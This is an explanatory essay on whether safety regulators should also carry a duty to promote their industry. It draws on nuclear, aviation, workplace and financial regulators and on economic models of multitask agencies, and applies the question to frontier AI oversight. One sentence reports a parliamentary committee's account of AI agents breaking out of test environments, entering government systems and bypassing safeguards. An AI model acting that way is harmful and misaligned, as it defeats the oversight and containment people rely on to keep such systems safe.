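# Safety and Promotion Mandates in Regulation, and the Choice for Frontier AI

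## What it means for a safety regulator to promote an industry

A safety regulator is a public body that sets and enforces limits on activities that can hurt people, such as flying aircraft, running nuclear reactors or selling household goods. Legislatures make safety the only purpose of some regulators, but require others to also help the industry they oversee grow, or at least avoid holding it back. People have long argued about whether this second duty damages safety work, and the argument tends to resume after accidents. Governments now face the same question as they design bodies to oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

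Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with their developers' voluntary cooperation and is not a regulator. The committee wants a separate statutory regulator that could pause high-risk training and delay or prohibit deployment (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). The US bills surveyed in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) range from giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Members of a new US House caucus hope to curb AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership in the field (Lau, Frame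 and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

The law that creates an AI regulator has to state the regulator's purpose. Legislators could direct it only to prevent harm, or also to help useful AI reach the people who would benefit from it. Opponents of adding the second goal fear that it would give officials a reason to approve something dangerous, while supporters worry that officials would otherwise have no reason to care what the public loses when they refuse approval.

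### Mandates, and what they are not

A mandate is the set of purposes that a law gives an agency, including any ranking among them. It differs from the agency's powers (what it can force others to do), its funding, its independence from politicians, and its culture (the staff's understanding of their job). Critics often blame the mandate for failures that began with one of these other factors.

The US centre that tests AI models is a good example. It sits in the Commerce Department and has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its research, and was recently asked to report informally to a White House office. No one in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it, as Transformer's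 *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. Adding the word "promote" to the centre's purposes, or removing it, would fix none of these problems. The government took "safety" out of the centre's name in 2025, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* treats as part of a wider shift in approach. The new name did not by itself change the centre's mandate, though it may well lead staff to give safety less weight.

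New leadership can greatly change how an agency behaves, even when its legal purpose stays the same. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how governments organise regulators, describes what happened at the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission after President Reagan appointed a pro-industry general counsel in 1981. The commission's litigation fell almost at once, even though this went against its culture, and rose just as abruptly when he left. Anyone comparing two regulators with different mandates therefore has to check whether their leadership also differed.

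### Two ways to be wrong

A restrictive rule is a rule or decision that bans, delays, limits or adds cost to an activity in order to reduce harm. Examples include refusing a licence and ordering six more months of tests. A regulator with power over such rules can make two kinds of mistake: a wrongful approval, which allows something whose harms exceed its benefits, and a wrongful restriction, which blocks or delays something whose benefits exceed its harms.

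The victims of a wrongful approval are usually easier to see than those of a wrongful refusal. When a product injures someone, that person can be identified and may sue, and investigators can trace the injury to the official who approved the product. People who would have gained from a product that never arrived mostly do not know it. Their loss can be measured, if at all, only by estimating what would have happened had the product been available.

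The opening pages of *Guardrails for growth* describe harms that have already happened and benefits that are projected. AI agents have broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. For the benefits, the committee uses OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth to calculate that the economy could be up to £400 billion larger after ten years. If a regulator were too strict, nobody could identify which households had missed out on that money.

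This asymmetry is the main reason to think a pure safety regulator will restrict too much, but two things complicate it. First, the people a good rule saves are as invisible as the people a bad rule deprives, so a successful safety regulator also struggles to show what it has achieved. Second, the company that wanted to sell the product is a visible victim of a wrongful restriction. It knows what the delay costs it and can afford to complain, so officials may hear a great deal about how their rules hurt firms and very little about how they hurt everybody else.

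### Five steps from safety alone to promotion

Mandates fall on a scale according to how much promotion they include, and real statutes contain wording for each step.

**Safety alone.** The Clean Air Act requires the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency to set national air-quality standards at levels "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards* describes this task as protecting health without considering costs.

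**Safety with costs considered.** The US Consumer Product Safety Commission exists to reduce injuries from products. Costs limit how it can do this, but they don't give it a second goal. Before it issues a safety standard, it must find that the standard's benefits "bear a reasonable relationship to its costs" (D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, 2023). It must also find that the standard is reasonably necessary to address an unreasonable risk, and that neither a voluntary standard nor a less burdensome requirement would be enough.

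A **no-unnecessary-limit clause** forbids a regulator from restricting an activity, or its benefits, more than safety requires. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its mission statement so that licensing "does not unnecessarily limit" the deployment of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Hanson (2025), the commission's chair at the time, argued in *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083* that this is much weaker than a duty to promote. The agency only has to avoid unnecessary limits, and the word "unnecessarily" implies that safety will make some limits necessary. Congress had also considered an early draft that would have amended the agency's founding statute, but chose to change only the mission statement.

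Before the bill passed, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had a very different view. He thought Congress was about to make the NRC protect the financial health of the industry and its investors. The text of the clause supports Hanson's view better. Lyman's fear is more plausible as a prediction about the NRC's culture, since the mission statement it adopted in 2025 includes "enabling" use and deployment, which is more encouraging language than anything in the clause.

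**A secondary growth objective.** A secondary objective is a goal that a regulator must pursue only as far as its primary objective allows. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees the conduct of financial firms, must advance the growth and international competitiveness of the British economy "so far as reasonably possible" while pursuing its primary duties, according to the FCA's *Our secondary objective*. Those duties concern consumers and markets rather than physical safety, but a safety regulator could easily be given the same structure. The FCA has to look for ways to support growth, whereas the NRC's clause requires only restraint.

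**An equal duty to promote.** Under govinfo's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, the US Secretary of Transportation licenses commercial rocket launches and must also "encourage, facilitate, and promote" them. Congress used the same three verbs for improving the safety of vehicles that carry people, and did not rank either task above the other. The wording differs slightly, though, because the Secretary "shall" promote launches but "may" issue regulations to carry out that particular safety duty. President Reagan's 1984 executive order gives an idea of what promotion involved day to day. The department that granted licences was also the applicants' advocate inside government. It was to speed up licence applications, act as the industry's single point of contact, and look for federal laws and regulations that might hurt the business so that it could recommend changes.

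A made-up case brings out how the steps differ. Suppose a regulator can choose among four testing rules for a product:

| Rule | Injuries prevented each year | Yearly cost to industry |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | $10 million |
| B | 100 | $50 million |
| C | 101 | $500 million |
| D | 95 | $1 million, and sales double |

A regulator that considers only safety chooses C if it decides that protecting the public requires preventing the last injury. A regulator that must also consider costs can reject C, because preventing one more injury than A does costs $490 million, and can reject B, because A prevents as many injuries for less money. The no-unnecessary-limit clause rules out B but need not rule out C, since a regulator could hold that safety requires preventing the last injury. A secondary growth objective also favours A over B, and gives the regulator a reason to look for other ways to help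 the industry, such as making decisions faster. Only a duty to promote the industry that is equal to the safety duty gives the regulator a reason to choose D, accepting five more injuries than under A in exchange for a larger industry.

The scale measures how far promotion enters into the regulator's purpose, not how lenient the regulator is. A regulator that weighs costs strictly may reject a rule that a regulator with a clause against unnecessary limits would keep. Hanson stressed that Congress had allowed the NRC to consider only public health and safety when deciding whether protection is adequate.

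A single-objective regulator is one whose legal purpose is safety alone, even if it may consider costs. The air-quality and consumer-product regulators are both of this kind, and so is the NRC, although it works under a restraint. The launch regulator is a dual-mandate regulator, which must both protect safety and promote the industry or technology it regulates. The FCA is similar, but its two goals are ranked. *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan's book on American agencies, uses a wider category, the multiple-purpose regulator, which has at least one regulatory and one non-regulatory programme. The non-regulatory programme may be promotion, but it may also be collecting taxes or setting interest rates.

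### Promoting firms, a technology or its benefits

"Promotion" covers at least three aims that can conflict. A regulator can promote firms by protecting their revenues, and the surest way to do that may be to keep competitors out. It can promote a technology by increasing its use, regardless of who sells it or whether buyers benefit. Or it can promote the technology's benefits to the public, which might mean speeding up one use and discouraging another.

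In the nuclear clause, Congress listed two of these separately, the deployment of nuclear energy and its benefits to society. Lyman objected that the clause would in practice serve the firms. The wording of the launch statute favors firms more directly, since it refers to launches "by the private sector" and to partnerships to build launch sites. Britain's growth objective covers the whole economy but adds "in particular the financial services sector", so the FCA would have to justify a rule that helped banks at the expense of their customers' businesses.

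Public benefit is the most attractive of the three aims and the hardest to administer. When Hanson's colleagues proposed that the NRC should work "for the benefit of society and the environment", he objected that staff could not act on the phrase beyond ensuring adequate protection. He added that what the public considers beneficial may change in a few years, and he preferred that the agency apply its expertise to technical questions. His objection is strongest where officials are good at judging hazards but have no special skill in judging what people want.

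A regulator can also promote a technology's benefits by working only on safety. *Guardrails for growth* argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that trust depends on managing the risks. If that is right, a strict regulator is already promoting the technology. But the argument covers only rules that reassure customers, and a mandate to promote would change the regulator's decision only on rules that customers would happily do without.

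### Separation and capture

Separation means moving promotion and safety regulation into different agencies, or into walled-off parts of one agency. Congress created separate agencies in 1974, when it split the Atomic Energy Commission. Separation within an agency can be quite informal. Carrigan and Poole mention separate offices, staff from different professions and computer systems that do not connect. But people who are separated stop sharing what they know with each other.

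A regulator is captured when it serves the interests of the industry it regulates instead of the public's. People often use the word for anything a dual-mandate regulator does that pleases industry, which confuses capture with the effects of the mandate itself. An official who gives up some safety for growth because the law requires that balance is obeying the legislature, and the remedy is to change the law. Capture can happen under any mandate, including one for safety alone, and it doesn't always produce lax rules, since an established firm may want a costly rule that its smaller rivals cannot meet.

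### What the evidence can settle

Theory can identify the conditions under which a second goal would crowd out the first, but not how often those conditions hold. Statutes and rulemaking records provide firmer evidence, showing which reasons officials could lawfully give for a decision and which they gave. But these sources omit rules that nobody proposed because staff expected them to fail, and the reasons officials wrote down were not always their real ones.

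Carrigan's statistical comparison of many agencies finds that multiple-purpose regulators generally perform worse than both agencies that only regulate and agencies that do little or no regulating. But his multiple-purpose category includes many roles besides promotion. Legislatures also do not assign mandates at random, so agencies with more than one role may perform worse because they were given harder problems.

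The memos and budgets of agencies that governments later split can show how conflicting purposes affected the agencies' work. These histories are weaker evidence of what caused the agencies' failures. As Carrigan notes, reforms after a disaster show that policymakers believed the agency's structure was to blame, or at least that reorganising it was a workable response. Because these reforms follow unusually bad years, the next few years would probably look better even if the reforms did nothing.

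Researchers can compare a regulator's record before and after it gains a growth duty, but an increase in rare disasters takes a long time to detect. Suppose disasters strike at random, once in thirty years on average, and a growth duty doubles the rate. The chance of three years without a disaster falls only from about 90 per cent to about 82 per cent, so three quiet years are almost no evidence that the duty is safe. Faster approvals are visible within months. Early results will therefore tend to make a growth duty look better than it is, and the same would be true for a frontier-AI regulator that had one.

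## What theory predicts when one agency has both jobs

A regulator can count the licences it issues every month, but it may wait decades to learn whether it has made a disaster less likely. Economists study problems like this with models of a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it. For a regulator, the principal is the legislature or a minister, and the agents are the officials. The principal can't see everything the agents do, so it rewards the results it can see, which gives agents with two jobs a reason to favour the one with more visible results.

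### Effort drifts to the job that is easier to measure

The basic model comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. The critics' effect is possible only because teaching involves several tasks, so pay affects how teachers divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

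Suppose an official divides her time between issuing licences and looking for hazards. Her superiors can count licences but cannot measure the accidents she prevents. They pay her a salary plus a bonus for licensing work. If an hour of either job tires her equally, even a small bonus will lead her to spend all her time on licences, because looking for hazards earns her nothing extra. Superiors who need both jobs done should therefore pay no bonus, even if they can measure licences perfectly. This works in the model because people on a fixed salary still do a reasonable amount of work and divide it as their superiors ask.

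In less extreme cases some bonus makes sense. When the superiors can measure licensing perfectly, the best bonus for an hour of it is:

value of the licensing hour − (hours of hazard work it displaces × value of an hour of hazard work)

If both kinds of work are worth $100 an hour and each hour of licensing displaces half an hour of hazard work, the best bonus for licensing is $50. If each hour of licensing displaces a full hour of hazard work, the best bonus is zero. If it displaces a full hour and hazard work is worth $200 an hour, the best bonus is minus $100, which means the superiors should penalise licensing.

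Governments seldom pay officials this way. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) gives several reasons: many public goals are hard to measure, laws rarely specify how much weight each goal should carry, and there is often no similar agency for comparison. Officials are more likely to be rewarded with a promotion, a bigger budget or a year of little criticism from the legislature. These rewards can steer effort just as a bonus does. For example, a minister who publishes average licensing times every quarter gives officials much the same incentive to process licenses quickly as a bonus for speed would.

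In the model, the job that is harder to measure suffers, and that is not always safety. Where injuries are frequent, as on roads, officials can show within a year or two that a safety rule worked, while the benefits of a quick approval may be impossible to count. Safety is most likely to suffer when harm is rare and severe.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, two workers should never share responsibility for a task. The employer should give the most measurable tasks to one worker and the least measurable to the other, even if the two are equally able. The first worker can then have strong incentives without neglecting work that is harder to measure. This argument for separation doesn't require any official to be biased or corrupt. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer may be right to ban one side activity while allowing a less valuable one, if staff would spend too much time on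 the first. By the same reasoning, promoting an industry could be well worth doing and still not belong in its safety agency.

But some tasks can't be split. Holmstrom and Milgrom doubt that a factory could separate speed from quality, because the same worker can always trade one for the other. Licensing has this problem too. A government can move subsidies and trade fairs to another department, but whoever reviews an application decides both how quickly and how carefully to do it.

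### Why a single mission sharpens incentives

In his 1993 lecture, Tirole argues that officials on fixed pay work hard to build a reputation, which brings promotion, re-election or a better job elsewhere. He adapts an earlier model by Holmström in which outsiders try to judge an official's talent from her results. In Tirole's version, her result equals talent multiplied by effort. If she makes no effort at a task, outsiders can learn nothing about her talent from the result, so they ignore it, and she has no reason to start trying. In a second equilibrium, or self-sustaining pattern, outsiders watch the task and she works hard at it because success makes her look able.

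The task that gets the attention may not be the more useful one. Tirole imagines students who could study mathematics, Latin or both. If universities select on mathematics, students neglect Latin. Latin grades then become a poor guide to talent, so universities have good reason to keep ignoring them.

In one of Tirole's examples, an official could divide her effort between two tasks, but a slight personal liking for one is enough to make her put all her effort into it. Outsiders then adjust their expectations. Balance is easier to sustain when officials show their ability mainly by succeeding at both tasks. This suggests that a dual-mandate regulator will balance safety and promotion better if its head wins praise only when the industry grows without accidents. If growth alone is enough to make her reputation, she will probably concentrate on growth.

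Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The economics of career concerns, part II*, find that multiple missions weaken officials' incentives and that uncertainty about the mission weakens them further. When outsiders can't tell which mission an official is pursuing, they give her less credit for success and less blame for failure. Specialised officials have stronger incentives, and agencies with several missions receive less autonomy.

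For example, suppose outsiders give their first impression of an official as much weight as one result. If she has one task, their new opinion is the average of that impression and her result, so improving the result by one point raises her reputation by half a point. If she has two tasks, they average the impression and both results, so an extra point on either raises her reputation by only a third of a point. The return on effort is a third lower for both jobs, so officials do both less well, rather than neglecting safety in order to promote, as they do in the multitask model.

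Tirole (2023), in *Socially Responsible Agencies*, sums this up as "grasp all, lose all" and warns of two practical dangers. An agency that gets a new mission without new money takes resources from its old one, especially if the new mission matters to politicians who influence its leaders' careers. Managers with several missions are also harder to hold to account, since they can excuse failing at one by claiming to have been pursuing another.

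But a focused agency can neglect other goals. Tirole's 1993 lecture quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who observed that agencies with a strong mission barely attend to anything else. Diplomats took little interest in embassy security, and power engineers thought less about conservation than about running their generators efficiently. In a 2009 article, *Too Many Things to Do*, the legal scholar Eric Biber argued that agencies tend to neglect secondary goals, especially those that are hard to measure or interfere with the main one. A regulator with a strong safety mission might likewise neglect the benefits the public loses through regulation.

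Biber's conditions give conflicting predictions for a regulator with a secondary growth objective. Growth ranks second in law, so the regulator is likely to neglect it. But approvals and waiting times are easier to count than disasters avoided, and if politicians ask about them every month, the regulator could neglect safety instead.

### Two rules and two typical errors

These models are mostly about how officials spend their time. Regulators also have to decide whether to adopt restrictive rules, and there a neglected goal shows up as too little weight in the decision. Take two proposed rules:

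- Rule A averts $200 million of expected harm a year and costs $150 million in lost benefits.
- Rule B averts $50 million of expected harm a year and also costs $150 million.

Society would gain $50 million a year from Rule A and lose $100 million a year from Rule B, so it should adopt A and reject B.

| How the regulator weighs the two sides | Rule A | Rule B | Yearly loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
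| Harm and lost benefits both at full weight | Adopts | Rejects | None |
| Lost benefits at less than one third of their weight | Adopts | Adopts | $100 million |
| Harm at less than three quarters of its weight | Rejects | Rejects | $50 million |

A regulator that gives little weight to lost benefits adopts Rule B, which is a wrongful restriction. Single-objective regulators typically make this error, especially those not allowed to consider costs at all. A dual-mandate regulator whose focus has shifted to promotion typically rejects Rule A, which is a wrongful approval because it lets an activity continue without a worthwhile limit.

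A single-objective regulator that must weigh costs properly gets both rules right, and so does a dual-mandate regulator that keeps its goals in balance. The effect of adding a duty to promote therefore depends on how the regulator already treats costs. If it has been ignoring them, the duty may lead it to drop Rule B. If it already counts them in full, officials may count the same lost benefits twice, first as a cost of the rule and again as a failure to promote. They would then count the $150 million as $300 million and reject Rule A.

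Equal weights in a statute would not guarantee the right answer either, because officials can only weigh what they can document. Suppose the industry proves its full $150 million, while the regulator's staff can document only $140 million of the $200 million in harm. Even-handed officials would still reject Rule A. They could make the opposite mistake with Rule B if the lost benefits would have gone to scattered customers who never knew what they were missing. If officials can document only $45 million of that loss, they will adopt the rule.

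A regulator biased towards safety does less damage than one biased against restrictions when a large enough share of the proposed rules are worth having. Adopting every proposal costs society $100 million for each rule like B, and rejecting every proposal costs $50 million for each rule like A. With these numbers, the regulator that adopts everything does less damage if more than two thirds of proposals resemble Rule A.

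### Two advocates or one neutral investigator

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to have two bodies, each arguing for one side, find the evidence instead of one neutral body.

An investigator might find evidence that a product is dangerous, evidence that it is valuable, both, or neither. The government would restrict the product if it saw only strong evidence of danger, and encourage its use if it saw only strong evidence of value. If she finds both, they cancel out and the government leaves things as they are, just as it does if she finds nothing. When her reward depends on the government's decision, she therefore cannot earn more for finding both than for finding neither. Once she has found evidence of danger, searching further can only weaken her case, so she has reason to stop, or to hide what she finds next.

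Hiring two advocates avoids this problem. One gains if the government restricts the product and the other gains if it doesn't, so each keeps looking for evidence whatever the other has found. *Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the argument to contracts that reward information as well as decisions, and finds that partisan investigators are still cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

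Advocates may hide evidence that hurts their own side, and they can't settle disputes between themselves. Tirole says in a 2023 paper that they need a referee, such as a prime minister who decides between an economics ministry and a spending ministry. He accepts that a single agency with several missions can resolve conflicts between goals more easily.

This changes what the model implies about separating the two jobs. Suppose a safety agency reports the harm that Rules A and B would avert, an industry department reports what they would cost, and a third body decides. With good evidence from both sides, the third body adopts A and rejects B. But governments often give the decision to the safety agency, while the industry department can only object. The safety agency is then both advocate and judge, and the model gives no reason to expect it to reject Rule B.

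The government may also not need to supply the second advocate, since firms already complain about what rules cost them. An official advocate would tell the decision-maker more by speaking for customers, or for rivals that haven't yet entered the market, than by repeating the firms' case.

A milder arrangement leaves one agency in charge but gives others a formal way to press it on goals it neglects. In *Public Agencies as Lobbyists* (2005), J. R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman studied US licensing of hydroelectric dams. The federal energy commission had long put power generation first, but in 1986 Congress told it to give equal consideration to fish, wildlife and other environmental values. DeShazo and Freeman argued that fish and wildlife agencies used their formal role in licensing to press the commission, and that this helped make it take the new duty seriously. A department that represents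 people waiting for a product could put similar pressure on a safety regulator. The regulator would then have to respond to evidence about lost benefits, even though promotion was not part of its own mandate.

### When combining the jobs works better

Engineers who review a design for a licence learn much of what they would need to know to inspect it later. When licensing work makes hazard work easier in this way, the number of displaced hours in the bonus formula is negative. If each hour of licensing work leads to an extra half-hour of hazard work, the best bonus rises from $100 to $150. Separate agencies would lose some of this gain, because each would have to learn the same things. Carrigan and Poole list shared information and less duplication as the main advantages of combining missions.

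Carrigan built a formal model that weighs such gains against goal ambiguity, meaning officials' uncertainty about how the politicians who oversee them would trade one goal for another. He based it on the US offshore oil regulator, so the two goals are preventing a large oil spill and collecting a set amount of tax. Much of the reasoning also applies to promoting an industry, though that is not the same as collecting tax.

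A politician has one budget for both goals. Outside conditions may be good or bad for each goal, with even odds. When they are good, the chance of success equals the share of the budget spent on that goal, and when they are bad, no amount of money helps. The politician can then organise the work in two ways:

- A combined agency sees the conditions for both goals before it divides the money. But it has to guess which goal the politician cares about more.
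- Two separate agencies each know exactly what their goal is. But the politician has to fix their budgets without seeing the conditions, and neither agency can pass unused money to the other.

A combined agency that knew the politician's preferences would never do worse than two separate ones, since it sees more and could always copy their division of the money. Ambiguity is therefore the only cost of combining in this model, and the question is whether it outweighs the gain from moving money around. For cases in which the politician would fund both goals, Carrigan's condition for combining can be written in simplified notation as:

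2δ(1 − k²) + (1 + k)² × m(2x − m) > 4x²

Here δ is the extra value the politician places on success at both goals, beyond the sum of what she places on each separately. The correlation k runs from −1, when outside events always help one goal and hurt the other, to 1, when they always help or hurt both. The strength of the politician's preference for one goal over the other is x, which is zero if she is indifferent and close to one if she cares almost entirely about one goal. The agency's estimate of x, adjusted for its own uncertainty, is m.

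A higher δ generally favours combining the two jobs. So does a correlation near zero, because the politician then knows least in advance about where the money will be useful. If k is 1, shifting money achieves nothing, and any error in the agency's estimate is enough to favour separation.

Suppose preventing the spill is worth 0.9 to the politician, collecting the tax 0.1 and achieving both 2.2, with a correlation of 0.5. Two separate agencies serve her better if a combined agency would have no idea which goal she prefers, but the combined agency does better if it guesses correctly and is more than about 66 per cent confident. The worst case is a combined agency that is confident but wrong, since a doubtful one would hedge. A legislature that wants to combine two jobs could therefore gain a lot by saying which comes first. This favours making one job a secondary objective over giving the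 agency two equal duties.

Carrigan defines success narrowly in the model, as the politician's satisfaction rather than the public's, and he assumes that the agency serves her faithfully. If she cares too little about spills, a combined agency that understands her perfectly will also care too little.

Carrigan's model may also undervalue safety spending when conditions are bad. In his example, a rise in oil prices makes taxes easier to collect and, by increasing drilling, makes spills harder to prevent. His combined agency would respond by moving its entire budget to tax collection, because in the model money spent on preventing spills would be wasted. In reality, another inspector may be most useful during a drilling boom, and a faithful agency would then move money towards safety. But the boom would also bring in tax revenue that everyone could see, and the multitask model gives reason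 to doubt that a real agency would shift money away from collecting it.

### Blame, honesty and possible tests

None of these models specifically accounts for scandal. Suppose a disaster would end an official's career, disasters happen at random once every thirty years on average, and she expects to stay in her post for four years. The chance of a disaster while she is in office is about one in eight. That risk may frighten her into caution whatever her mandate, in which case a dual-mandate regulator could also adopt Rule B. Or she may decide that she will probably leave before a disaster happens, and take credit for fast approvals in the meantime.

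The models also differ in how honest officials are assumed to be. Holmstrom and Milgrom's agent follows his own interests without breaking any rules, while Carrigan's agency wants only what the politician wants. Tirole's 1993 lecture considers officials who know more than their political masters and could release only the information that suits an interest group. His remedy of giving such officials less discretion and making them follow fixed rules protects against capture. But it also stops honest officials from using what they know, and letting them use it was the main reason for combining the jobs.

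A promotion duty could make dishonesty easier to hide. An official who wants to favour a firm under a safety-only law has to claim that its product is safe, and other experts can check that claim. With a dual mandate, she can admit the danger and say growth justified it, which is much harder to disprove.

Researchers can test several of these ideas. If dual-mandate agencies do worse at both jobs, that supports the career model, and if they do worse only at the job that is harder to measure, that supports the multitask model. Researchers can also survey staff about how clear their agency's goals are, and check time records to see whether inspection hours fall after a minister starts publishing licensing times. If measurement is the problem, dual-mandate agencies should also do relatively well where injuries are common and badly where the main danger is a rare disaster.

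The two typical errors are much harder to count directly, because the victims of a wrongful restriction are difficult to find. If we counted only proven mistakes, we would therefore find more of them at dual-mandate regulators, even if both kinds of regulator were wrong equally often.

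## How regulators weigh the cost of a restrictive rule

Regulators usually have to publish the reasons for their decisions, so their reasons are easier to trace than their mistakes, which are hard to count. The law limits which reasons they may give, and the rules on how they must treat cost vary widely, even among regulators whose only purpose is safety.

### Four legal standards under a single objective

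The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must ignore cost when it sets national air-quality standards. When it tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles in 1997, trucking companies and other businesses argued that it should have considered what the new limits would cost them. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). Congress had told the agency to protect public health and had explicitly mentioned costs in other parts of the same law, so the Court would not assume that Congress also meant them to count here. Justice Scalia added that if anyone could prove the EPA had secretly considered costs, a court would have to strike the standard down.

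States can consider costs later, when they decide which factories and vehicles must cut their emissions. The EPA also has some room for judgement, since a standard can protect public health without removing every risk, as Justice Breyer pointed out in a separate opinion. Earlier in the same case, a federal appeals court told the EPA to consider evidence that ground-level ozone shields people from some ultraviolet light. So a regulator that is barred from considering financial costs may still have to consider the harm to health that its own rule would cause.

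The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". It once cut the limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out the new limit because OSHA had not shown that workers faced a significant risk under the old one. Under the lead opinion's rough guide, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly insignificant, but a reasonable person might well call a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes significant. OSHA gathered more evidence and adopted the same limit again in 1987.

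In 1981 textile manufacturers argued to the Supreme Court that OSHA should have compared costs with benefits before it limited cotton dust, which causes a lung disease. The Court rejected the argument, holding that "feasible" in OSHA's statute means capable of being done, and that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it put workers' health ahead of every other consideration, short of requiring the impossible. Lower courts treat a limit as feasible if the industry as a whole can survive it, even if some firms close. OSHA therefore has to show that a risk is significant and that the industry can bear the cost of reducing it, but not that the reduction is worth the cost.

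British employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The meaning of this phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an underground roadway collapsed. The judge said that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave out a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

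The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces this law, has never fixed a ratio for gross disproportion. But it gave figures to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the 1980s, and has since used them as a starting point for nuclear sites. A precaution for workers can be worth requiring even if it costs up to three times the value of its benefits. For the public, the factor is about two when the risk is low and ten when it is high.

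The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must ensure "adequate protection" of the public whatever it costs. When the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the NRC's rules on cost, a federal appeals court held in 1987 that the NRC could not consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate, but could consider it when requiring more. The backfit rule governs those further requirements for plants the NRC has already approved. Before requiring an upgrade, the NRC must find that it would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the cost. It can skip this test if the upgrade is necessary for adequate protection, or if the plant is breaking an existing rule.

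Adequate protection has no numerical threshold, so commissioners who consider an upgrade essential can avoid the cost test by classifying it as adequate protection. Inspectors may also avoid the test. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1994 study, paid for by nuclear utilities, which found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. In a survey for the study, 41 per cent of plant employees reported retribution for refusing NRC requests. The utilities had an interest in that finding, though the NRC's inspector general confirmed some of the study's other conclusions.

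The table applies these standards to a made-up safety measure that would cost $30 million and prevent $10 million of harm. It also includes the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which must find a reasonable relationship between benefits and costs.

| Law | What decides the matter | Would the law require or allow the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| US air quality | Whether public health requires it | Yes, if health requires it |
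| US workplace toxins | Whether the risk is significant and the industry can bear the cost | Yes, if both are true |
| British workplace safety | Whether the cost is grossly disproportionate | Borderline |
| US nuclear, adequate protection | Whether adequate protection requires it | Yes, if it does |
| US nuclear, further upgrades | Whether a substantial safety gain justifies the cost | Probably not |
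| US consumer products | Whether benefits bear a reasonable relationship to costs | Probably not |

None of these regulators has a duty to promote an industry, but some would have to ignore the $20 million gap, and others would probably reject the measure because of it.

### Ranked duties and the meaning of "high"

Some legislatures give a regulator several duties and say which comes first. Under Britain's Transport Act 2000, the Civil Aviation Authority must maintain a high standard of safety in air traffic services, and this duty takes priority over its others. The lower duties include furthering the interests of airlines, airports and passengers, promoting efficiency, and ensuring that the companies it licenses can finance their work. When the lower duties conflict, the authority must do what it thinks reasonable in light of them all.

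How the ranking resolves a conflict between safety and cost depends largely on how the authority interprets the word "high". If it decides that safety is already high, it can weigh any further improvement against the interests of airlines, much as the NRC weighs upgrades beyond adequate protection. If it believes that every possible improvement is part of a high standard, safety always takes priority, and the lower duties matter only when options are equally safe. Carrigan's model suggested that a legislature could gain a lot by telling officials which goal comes first. The Transport Act does that, but it leaves officials to decide how much safety is enough.

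### A cost test from the White House

A president can also impose a cost test. Since 1981 most US agencies have had to send their major rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which checks whether the benefits justify the costs. President Clinton's 1993 order kept this system but exempted independent commissions, including the NRC and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. In February 2025 President Trump extended the review to them.

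White House review cannot override a statute. When the EPA sets a new air-quality standard, it gives the White House a cost estimate but must ignore that estimate when choosing the limit. But where the law leaves room for judgement, a safety commission now has to satisfy officials who work for the president, and presidents usually want economic growth. These officials can send a rule back or delay it, so promotion can influence a safety regulator even if Congress deliberately left it out of the mandate.

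In principle, the office could also push agencies to do more. In 2001 it sent letters suggesting that OSHA encourage employers to install defibrillators and urging the Food and Drug Administration to finish a rule on labelling trans fats. But such letters are rare. The office mostly reviews what agencies send it, so it can stop a bad rule much more easily than it can notice that a good one is missing.

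### Infant seats on aircraft

American airline passengers must wear seat belts, but a parent may hold a child under two. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, has spent decades asking the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require infants to travel in their own restraints. The FAA agrees that infants are safer in restraints and encourages parents to use them. But infants on laps generally fly free, and the FAA fears that parents who had to buy another ticket would drive instead, which is far more dangerous. The FAA first raised this objection in 1985, according to the NTSB's *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004).

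Until October 1996, the FAA had a duty to promote aviation as well as keep it safe. It has considered infant seats several times, both before and after that date, so its reasoning under the two mandates is unusually easy to compare.

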